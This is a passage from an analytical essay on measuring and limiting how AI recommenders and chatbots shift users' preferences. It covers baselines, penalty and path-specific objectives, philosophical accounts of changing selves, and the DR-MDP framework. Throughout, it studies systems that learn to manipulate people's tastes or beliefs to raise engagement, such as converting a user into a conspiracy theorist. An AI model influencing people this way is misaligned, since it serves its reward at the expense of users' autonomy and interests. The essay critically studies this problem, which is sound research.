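It is often easier to keep the platform and replace only the algorithm. According to Carroll and colleagues, the most common substitute is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on such a feed as a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to measure how much personalisation increased the reach of politicians' posts, and found that it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

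Shops and music services often use popular items as the baseline instead. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which 95% of customers got the normal recommender and 5% got popular items. In another, with about 900,000 Spotify subscribers, the control group saw the most popular podcasts. These comparisons show what personalisation adds, but neither chronological feeds nor popularity lists are neutral. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and a popularity list favours whatever is already popular. A personalised service that keeps giving a folk-music fan folk music will seem to have influenced her when we compare her with someone who got the week's hits.

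Random selection avoids both biases. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe natural change as, ideally, how a user's preferences would change if she could see and take in everything on offer, so that nobody's selection steered her. No such users exist, so they substitute users who see random items. They treat two courses as "safe shifts", meaning changes that are unlikely to be especially harmful: keeping one's initial preferences, and changing as one would with a random recommender. The further a system moves people from these, the more it deserves investigation.

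The study measures the distance by what the user would think of her own choices. Let *u*ₜ be her preferences at time *t* under the recommender, *s*ₜ her preferences on the safe course, and *x*ₜ the item she chooses under the recommender. Preferences and items are lists of numbers, and multiplying them together gives the value of the item to her. The distance is then

*D* = Σₜ E[*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *s*ₜ · *x*ₜ].

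If a recommender has given someone a taste for celebrity gossip, she might pick a story that she values at 9 but would have valued at 2 on the safe course. That choice adds 7 to the distance.

Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and most started near the same point. Users drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. In two regions of the circle their choices were more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the whole interaction gathered users' tastes into one region. One trained to maximise engagement only at the next step did the same more weakly. When users were shown random items, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

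The researchers then trained both recommenders with a penalty for moving users off the safe courses. In practice, they added two scores to engagement, with equal weight: the value of users' choices by their initial preferences, and the value by the preferences they would have had with random items. Averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, the results were:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
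|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender gave users the most of what they wanted at the time, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. With the penalty, that value became positive, but engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree.

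The penalised system was trained on that sum, so its high score is unsurprising. The method still worked when the researchers had to estimate preferences from users' clicks, as a company would, and this result is more informative. The estimates overstated the unpenalised long-term system's score, putting it at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, but it still came out well below the penalised system, which had an estimated score of 15.15 and a true score of 15.52. The study doesn't show how often real recommenders gain by shifting tastes, because the researchers built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by doing so.

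Treating a random feed as the safe baseline can also be a mistake. Suppose a recovering alcoholic asks a video app to hide anything about alcohol, and her cravings fade. A random feed would have included bars and beer advertisements, and she might have relapsed. Measured against that feed, the app has moved her away from her "natural" preferences by doing what she asked.

### Removing the reward for influence

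Developers can try to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing people, instead of penalising it for doing so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world a "delicate state" if what we want for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Their method scores each action as if the delicate state would follow its natural course whatever the system did.

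They illustrate this with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the new method, the robot is scored as if the person stays on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way. A recommender trained like this would offer chess videos to someone who has taken up chess, but would gain nothing in training from making her take it up.

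The method needs a forecast of the natural course, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make one:

- Policy baseline: choose a default policy that you trust, and simulate how the delicate state would change under it.
- State baseline: write down a rule for how the state usually changes.
- Fixed state: assume that it stays as it is.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A rule is enough if we know how people usually change, and a fixed state is reasonable if we expect little change.

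They tried all three in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The policy baseline again used a random recommender as its default. Each version reduced the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. But preferences still drifted, even when the recommender chose completely at random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so any recommender would change them.

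For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to sway them in many directions. They add that this could fail if the content a person finds most interesting also happens to radicalise him, because a recommender designed only to interest him would then radicalise him too.

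### A human tutor

Few people want a tutor, human or artificial, to leave a pupil as she would have been without one. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline depend on the setting. It may be minimal intervention in some settings and what a human tutor would do in education. Other ordinary alternatives, such as an internet search or a set of information cards, can also serve as baselines. Influence is then the difference between the system's effect on a person and the effect the alternative would have had.

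Their "bounded influence" constraint limits how far a system may move people from the chosen baseline. Let *π* be the system's policy and *π*₀ now stand for the baseline policy, whatever it is. The gap at time *t* is the distance *d* between the person's expected preferences under the two:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[*θ*ₜ | *π*], E[*θ*ₜ | *π*₀]).

A policy is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget *B*, and no single gap exceeds a limit *δ*:

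Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* for every *t*.

Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics starts at 40 out of 100, and we measure it at the end of each month. An AI tutor would make her keener, as a human tutor would, while a drill app would teach her the same methods without affecting her interest. Her expected interest would be:

| Month | No system | Human tutor | AI tutor | Drill app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
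| 1 | 40 | 48 | 46 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 56 | 54 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 64 | 62 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 40 |

Suppose the budget for all gaps together is 40 points and the limit on any one gap is 15. Compared with no system, the AI tutor's gaps are 6, 14, 22 and 30. They add up to 72 and the last two exceed 15, so the AI tutor breaks both limits. The drill app has no gaps and passes. Compared with a human tutor, the AI tutor's gaps are 2, 2, 2 and 0, well within both limits. The drill app now fails, with gaps of 8, 16, 24 and 30 that add up to 78. Changing the baseline reverses which product is acceptable, even though the pupil and the software are the same in both comparisons.

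The example also shows that the limit on single gaps restricts the size of the gap, however slowly it grew, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to restrict the speed of change. The AI tutor never moves the pupil more than 8 points in a month but still breaks the limit in month three. Limiting speed would require restricting how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

A lasting change uses more of the budget than a passing one, because the gap counts again at every step. A 5-point change that lasts ten months uses 50 points, while one that fades after a month uses 5. This seems sensible, because some effects of feeds fade. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that showing people fewer hostile partisan posts made them 5.05 points less angry and 3.68 points less sad while they used the feed. Showing them more made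 them 5.13 points angrier and 4.38 points sadder. Neither version had a significant effect on emotions after the experiment.

Another weakness is that the constraint compares only expected preferences. If an AI tutor were equally likely to raise a pupil's interest to 60 or lower it to 20, her expected interest would still be 40, the same as without the tutor, so the measured gap would be zero. Natural evolution, as defined above, would reveal this influence because it compares whole distributions.

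The human baseline fails when the humans themselves treat people badly. Suppose most physics tutors in a town discourage girls from studying engineering. Measured against them, an AI tutor that discouraged girls just as much would count as having no influence, while one that treated girls and boys alike would count as having a lot. Anyone who picks "a human tutor" as the baseline presumably means a good one, and has to say what makes a tutor good.

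### When the system is everywhere

To use "no system" as the baseline, we have to find or imagine people whom the system hasn't affected. This becomes harder as more people use it. Even if the student had never opened the chatbot, she might have been influenced by a flatmate who formed an opinion of law firms by asking one. People who leave Facebook for an experiment still have friends who use it, and still read newspapers that write stories to do well on it.

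A person's own past can also distort the comparison, as an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) shows. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (participant count from Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made people's opinions more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

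The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Their chronological feeds were therefore not a true "no algorithm" baseline, and switching the algorithm off would not necessarily reverse the effects of switching it on. This may also be why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. An experiment that takes a system away from its users measures what happens when they stop using it, which can differ greatly from what would have happened if they had never started.

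The result also makes it less safe to assume that political beliefs are stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. It doesn't refute that assumption, because we don't know whether the algorithm got more engagement by shifting people's views or shifted them as a side effect.

The objection is strongest against claims about a system's total effect on society. An experiment that randomly assigns individuals can't show what politics would be like if social media had never existed. But developers usually face narrower questions, such as whether to rank posts differently or release a new version of a chatbot. For these, they can compare people who have the change with people who don't. It doesn't matter that both groups live in a world full of chatbots, as long as developers don't call the second group "uninfluenced".

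### When the undisturbed course is bad

Suppose a teenager's friends are gradually teaching him to despise immigrants, and without intervention his hostility will rise from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale over a year. A chatbot that answers his questions honestly keeps him at 20. Compared with his natural evolution, it has moved him 40 points. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever immigrants came up might not have moved him at all, so only this second chatbot would be acceptable under a strict limit on influence.

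Comparing him with his initial state instead would fix this case, since he ends the year where he began. But it wouldn't fix the case of a boy who had already reached 60 before he started using the chatbot, because bringing him down to 20 would again count as 40 points of influence.

Kanwal and Tran accept the objection. They say a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but inadequate where people's existing course includes addiction, discrimination or violence, and that protecting a person's agency may then require intervention. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that the natural evolution of preferences isn't always good, so training objectives based on it give up the chance to help people do better. Preferences shaped by deprivation raise the same difficulty, because leaving them alone can leave someone resigned to very little.

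One reply is to choose a better baseline, such as a good teacher who would have challenged the boy's friends. That may well be right, but it depends on a view about which attitudes a teacher should encourage, so the baseline is no longer neutral. It seems clearer to keep natural evolution as the measure of influence, admit that the honest chatbot influenced the boy a great deal, and defend that influence because prejudice is bad. A limit on influence would then need exceptions, and someone would have to decide who may grant them.

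### Distance without direction

The last objection is that distance from a baseline measures how much someone changed but not whether the change was good. Moving the boy from 60 to 20 is as large a change as moving another boy from 20 to 60. Likewise, any distance measure based only on people's ratings will give the same figure for Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories as for Diana's nudge off the couch.

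Kanwal and Tran say they worry about large or rapid shifts especially when these leave people worse off, but the bounded-influence formula doesn't represent whether people are worse off. They add other constraints for that, such as a rule that the system must not increase factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences.

The measure in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study is a partial exception, because it values a person's choices by the preferences she used to have, or by those she would have had after seeing random items, so it is partly a standard as well as a distance. It can even be negative. In the simulation, the choices made by users of the penalised long-term recommender were worth slightly more by their initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), which gives a "distance" of −0.93. Using such a measure means letting those initial preferences, or the ones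 a random feed would have produced, help determine what counts as good, and it isn't obvious that they should.

Measuring only how far a system moves people's beliefs and preferences from a baseline can still be useful, since a system that moves millions of people far from any reasonable baseline deserves a closer look. But a small distance is weak evidence that a system is harmless. A patient could die because a chatbot told her the wrong dose of one medicine, even though all her preferences and nearly all her beliefs may be what they would have been without it.

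## Which preferences should judge a change of preferences

The student's move from law to carpentry is a loss by the preferences she had in October and a gain by those she had the following spring. Anyone who judges the move by her preferences has to decide which of them count.

Philosophers have mostly met this problem in decisions that people make for themselves. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends, which a child would take away, but he has seen some of those friends become parents and come to value time with their child more. The usual advice to choose by what you believe and value works for deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, but it doesn't tell Pettigrew whether to use the values he has or the ones he would acquire. A further worry arises when a chatbot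 changes someone, because the chatbot has helped determine which later self can be asked about the change.

### Earlier preferences

One reason to judge by the earlier preferences is that the chatbot hadn't yet affected them. Another is that people often want their present ideals to govern their future, even if they later change their minds. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) distinguishes wanting something only if we will still want it from wanting it regardless. A bachelor may want to be married only if he would still want it once he was married. But someone who wants to be honest usually wants to be honest in ten years even if he has stopped caring about honesty by then.

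Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a famous case of this kind. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. Carroll and colleagues describe an everyday version, in which Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger.

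One problem with judging a change by earlier preferences is that people outgrow some of their ideals. Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, then lost interest and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Few people would tell her to join the band because she used to want to be a musician. Judging by earlier preferences also requires us to say how much earlier. If the student's wishes in October outrank her wishes in spring, it isn't clear why her wishes at six don't outrank both.

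L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives another reason to doubt the earlier self's preferences. Some experiences change what a person values, and she can't know beforehand what they will be like. Parenthood is the standard example. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) adds emigration, since people's values tend to shift towards those of the country they move to. If Paul is right, a childless person who ranks parenthood low is ranking something she can't yet properly imagine. But the later self may not be a better judge, because a devoted parent may no longer appreciate what was good about life without children.

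*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this to AI assistants, which mostly can't foresee how such an experience would affect a user. An assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences gives no weight to her future selves, and may steer her away from experiences that would help her grow. In the paper's model, the more strongly assistants anchored to past preferences, the worse off the population became, although faster updating could undo part of the damage.

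### Later preferences

The case for later preferences is that people learn from living with their choices. Kanwal and Tran build this into a measure they call reflective endorsement, which is how far a person supports the whole course of events leading up to a chosen time *T*, judged by the preferences she holds at *T*. They use a single *T* for simplicity, and mention that one could instead require her approval over a longer period.

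The difficulty is that influencing someone can also make them approve of the influence. Suppose developers train Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. She now endorses the change, though she would have found it horrifying beforehand.

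The same flaw appears even without manipulation. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child conceived in three months would face no such risk. She should wait, even though she would love a child conceived now and be glad she had him rather than anyone else.

Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning makes the wrong comparison. It uses the preferences Deborah would have after conceiving now to compare her child with one she never had. On Pettigrew's view, she should compare how much she would value her child if she conceived now with how much she would value her child if she waited. She would love either child equally, so her present wish for a child without the risk decides between them.

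He separates the two comparisons with a story about dessert. Pill A makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate the ice cream slightly less. With invented ratings, the possibilities look like this:

| | Lemon sorbet | Chocolate ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| After pill A | 8 | 9 |
| After pill B | −9 | −8 |

Suppose a cafeteria offers you either pill A followed by sorbet, or pill B followed by ice cream. Whichever you choose, you will end up thinking that ice cream is the better dessert. But you will love the sorbet after pill A and hate the ice cream after pill B, so you should choose pill A and the sorbet.

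Later preferences can also fail to determine which option is better. Bykvist imagines a philosopher choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. If his actual later preferences set the standard, the Oxford life is better for him only if he leads it, so he would need to know which life he will choose before he could work out which to choose. In a second example, a person will regret her choice whether she marries or stays single.

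### How each life feels from the inside

Bykvist himself holds that a life is good for someone to the degree that she favours it while leading it. How she would have felt about it if she had led a different life is irrelevant. His *Prudence for Changing Selves* applies the same view to which option it is prudent to choose.

He uses tables in which positive numbers mean that a person favours a life and negative numbers that she disfavours it. In one of them, a woman's attitudes are:

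| | Towards life 1 | Towards life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While leading life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6. Yet she would feel neutral about life 1 if she led it, and pleased with life 2 if she led that instead. Bykvist concludes that life 2 is better for her, and that a person's preference between two lives should not decide which is better. On this view, law is better for the student in the earlier example, by ratings of 8 to 7.

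Carroll and colleagues construct an almost identical case and reach a different conclusion. A person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and being influenced again gets 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings she gives at each step will therefore influence her, even though she would rather be left alone both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect that preference.

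Bykvist could accept this, because a theory of what is good for a person doesn't by itself determine what others may do to her. Life 2 may be the better life for the woman in his table, but it may still be wrong for a chatbot to push her into it despite an objection she would have either way.

His view has two limits as a standard for influence. He assumes that each person's attitudes stay the same throughout a given life, so he sets aside conflicts between a person's attitudes at twenty and at fifty. He also counts only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic. This could exclude the enthusiasm of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, but the verdict would then come from a judgment about how Bob acquired his enthusiasm.

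### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew gives every self a say. He treats a person as a collective, rather like a university that has had different members over the years, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self decides on behalf of them all, using its own beliefs about what is likely to happen but a weighted average of everyone's values. The value of an outcome *w* is

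*U*(*w*) = *α*₁*U*₁(*w*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*w*) + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ(*w*),

where *U*ᵢ(*w*) is how much the self at time *i* values *w* if *w* comes about, and the weights *α* add up to 1.

His example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or join the police. She values directing her own work, which police officers can rarely do, but she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more. Suppose she would rate the conservation job at 7 both now and later, and the police job at 3 now and 8 later. If her later self has weight *α* and her present self has weight 1 − *α*, the police job is worth 3(1 − *α*) + 8*α* = 3 + 5*α*. This exceeds 7 only if *α* is above 0.8, so she should join the police only if her later preferences count more than four times as much as her present ones.

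Pettigrew suggests that the weights might depend on whether the present self has benefited from another self's sacrifices, how closely memories and beliefs connect the two, and how far they share values. A past self who gave up evenings for years to learn the violin may have earned some say in whether the present self sells the instrument. He doesn't think these considerations fix the weights exactly, and Open for Debate says they leave "a lot of wiggle room".

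That leaves room for very different verdicts. Suppose Bob's rating of conspiracy theories would rise from −100 to 100 if the system converted him. If his earlier and later selves get equal weight, one showing is worth (−100 + 100) / 2 = 0, which is less than the 10 he gives to being left alone, so the system should leave him alone. But if the converted Bob's rating were 130, the average would be 15 and the system should convert him. The verdict depends on whether his later rating is 100 or 130, on a scale that has to mean the same for two selves who disagree about nearly everything. Giving less weight to selves with very different values protects the earlier Bob, but it also discounts the later selves of people who have grown the most.

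Weighting also lets a company rig the result if it can create the future preferences that will be counted. Pettigrew devised the rule for people choosing on their own behalf, who may be entitled to take risks with their future values that nobody else may take for them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have written a great deal about what preference change means for rational choice but have hardly considered what it means for autonomy.

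### Wanting to acquire a value

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. Someone who takes a class in classical music may find most of it dull. She goes because she dimly senses that something in it is worth loving, and she hopes to see it better by the end. Her earlier self can't fully justify the effort, since she doesn't yet love the music, but she worked towards the later love rather than merely having it happen to her.

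Pettigrew describes a similar character, Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time. But Giang wishes he cared slightly less about seriousness, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. If he asked a chatbot to help him lighten up, his earlier self would have a reason to welcome the change, even though he ranked frivolity last at the time.

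Aspiration could justify the chatbot's influence on the student if she had gone to it hoping to find out whether she could love making things, but not if she had only wanted help with her law school application. However, people also change in good ways they never aspired to, as new parents often do, and they can aspire to bad changes. For example, a man who has watched three conspiracy videos may sincerely want to become someone who sees through every deception.

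### Putting the choice into a formal model

Carroll and colleagues supply a notation in which these positions can be compared. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the system's action. The standard model has one fixed reward function, which scores every action. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process or DR-MDP, lets the reward function change with the person. It has five parts,

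*M* = (*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*):

- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states *θ* the person can be in.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from *θ* to *θ*′.
- *R*(*θ*; *s*, *a*, *s*′) is how a person in cognitive state *θ* rates action *a* when it takes the world from *s* to *s*′.

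A person in one cognitive state can rate what the system would do to her in another. The sceptical Bob, for instance, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even at a time when he would believe them. So each *θ* can pass judgment on an entire course of events. If no policy is best according to every reachable *θ*, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to choose which ratings to add up. Over *H* steps, three of the choices are:

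- Earlier preferences: Σₜ *R*(*θ*₀; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)
- Preferences at each moment: Σₜ *R*(*θ*ₜ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)
- Later preferences: Σₜ *R*(*θ*_{*H*}; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

In Bob's case, showing him conspiracy theories makes him a believer by the next step, and leaving him alone makes him a sceptic again. If Bob starts as a sceptic and the system has three steps, the totals are:

| Whose ratings count | Never show | Always show |
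|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob at each moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Judged by his preferences at each moment, Bob dislikes only the first showing. Over two steps, that dislike would be enough to protect him, because −100 + 100 = 0 is less than the 20 he gets from being left alone. Over three or more steps, the pleasure he gets after the system has changed him outweighs his initial displeasure. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the person can be more satisfied on average after the change than she could ever be without it, a system that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction will bring about the change, given enough time. They argue that recommender systems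 trained to maximise clicks over a long period come close to having this objective.

A defender of moment-by-moment satisfaction could say that if the ratings are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the two Bobs use the same rating scale. If they do, the sceptic could protect himself by rating the theories at −1,000 instead of −100. The believer could then raise his own rating to win, and the two could continue this indefinitely.

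Counting only Bob's starting preferences gives the right answer if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, and if he happened to become a sceptic, it would convert him back.

An objective that counts only a person's initial preferences can still give a system a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a story adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. Once he was a poet, he would hate it and rate each further step at −10. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, destroying the ambition it was serving in the process. Some readers may think being a poet is worth the misery to someone who wanted it that much, but the assistant would keep going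 however miserable he became, because its objective doesn't count his misery.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each fails in at least one of their examples, either by permitting influence that seems wrong or by forbidding nearly everything.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
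| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it favours converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences, and can make Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but only for policies that leave her natural evolution unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
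| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and still favours some harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

A myopic objective rewards clickbait because it includes the reader's immediate enjoyment of the headline and the click, but not the later loss of trust in the recommendations. A system with a longer horizon would avoid clickbait, so shortening a system's horizon removes some bad incentives and introduces others.

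It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately but scored it by how long it would keep someone watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining a system on such a measure leads it to behave as if it had planned the whole session.

The privileged objective is the most flexible, because the chosen cognitive state could be the one the person would have with full information and no biases. The difficulty is then deciding what an ideal state of mind would be.

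### Changes that no self would object to

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it tries to avoid taking sides between selves. They call a policy *π* unambiguously desirable if no reachable cognitive state ranks it below *π*₀, the policy of doing nothing. Write EU(*θ*, *π*) for the total rating that a person in state *θ* would expect to give the policy. The condition is

EU(*θ*, *π*) ≥ EU(*θ*, *π*₀) for every reachable *θ*.

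Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every *θ* and better for some.

The proposal works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor would be equally happy with either. Taylor the cook would rank cooking first, and Taylor the teacher would rank teaching first, but all three agree that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. It only checks whether each Taylor considers a policy better or worse than inaction, so it doesn't need to compare how strongly they feel.

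Few cases are so convenient. The sceptical Bob prefers inaction to any policy that sometimes shows him conspiracy theories, so only inaction passes. Most people want that result for Bob, but the tired Diana vetoes her AI trainer's nudges to exercise in the same way. In general, doing nothing always passes, and any other policy needs the consent of every self the system could bring about.

"Could" makes the rule demanding, because a cognitive state counts as reachable if any policy open to the system might produce it, even one that nobody would ever choose. Suppose an AI tutor could make a pupil loathe mathematics. If it did, she would rate every lesson below no lesson, so her possible objection rules out good teaching, even though the tutor would never have made her that way. Bykvist would presumably say that we shouldn't consult this possible self, since she will never live either of the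 lives in question. Excluding such selves would make the rule more useful, but someone would have to decide which ones to exclude, and the rule was meant to avoid such decisions.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too conservative. They suggest that if a system can do nothing that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, its developers might reflect on whether to build it. This suggestion seems reasonable for a persuasive news feed but too strict for a personal trainer, whose clients pay to be pushed even when they are tired and want to stop.

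### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics of a case can't always determine the right verdict, because Bob's case and Diana's are mathematically identical. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. If the system's objective depends only on the ratings and on how actions change people, the same action will be optimal in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

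One can resist this by giving up the intuition about Diana. Carroll and colleagues mark leaving her on the couch as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, because she may have good reason to want some peace. But other stories fit the same numbers. A smoker might hate his coach's messages on the first day and a week later be grateful for all of them, even those that came when he didn't want them. It is much harder to deny that any of these stories differs from Bob's than to doubt the intuition about Diana.

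A better objection is that the model is incomplete. If it matters that the theories are false, or that Diana signed up for a trainer, the model should include those facts. Carroll and colleagues reply that nobody can list and measure everything relevant in advance, and that developers learn ratings from behaviour, so they could easily get the same numbers in both cases. Completing the model is therefore difficult in practice, but the objection still narrows the conclusion to rules that use only ratings and their changes. Such a rule can't be right about both Bob and the smoker, but one that also considers whether a person's new beliefs are true, or whether they asked for help, might be.

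### Revision or noise

The model assumes that we know a person's preferences at each step. But someone who gives a new answer may have changed her mind, or she may have been tired. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people's moral choices change over a few days when no one tries to persuade them.

Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of 1,410 participants, 404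 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less stable when the features were more evenly balanced. Participants who weighed more features or took longer to answer changed their answers more often.

Keswani and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers divided people at the median on both measures, which produced four groups:

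| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They relied on fewer features, having started with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little: they used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They shifted weight substantially between features |

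AI models trained on each person's own choices made more mistakes about the least stable group than about the most stable group. With one method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher. In three of the four sessions tested, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as time passed after training.

Some of these changes look like revisions. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them by making choices, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. But Keswani and colleagues point out that tired people also simplify, and a hospital wouldn't want a system to copy decisions made by someone who ignored half the file. Both explanations predict the same choices. The least stable group is just as hard to interpret, because its members may have been rethinking their priorities or answering carelessly. They answered faster than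 the other group with unstable answers, which is slight evidence of carelessness.

Keswani and colleagues take the links with difficulty and deliberation as evidence that the changed answers aren't just random noise. That is fair, but people can change their answers without revising their preferences. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing her view of either.

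The order of the answers would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose two people each see a pair six times over three sessions. One chooses A, A, A, A, B, B and the other A, B, A, A, B, A. Both chose A four times out of six, so they get the same stability score. But the first person seems to have changed her mind before the last session and kept her new view, while the second changed her answer within a session and then changed it back. A lasting switch that also appears in similar cases is better evidence of revision than the overall rate of change. Even so, two weeks is a short time, and the participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions.

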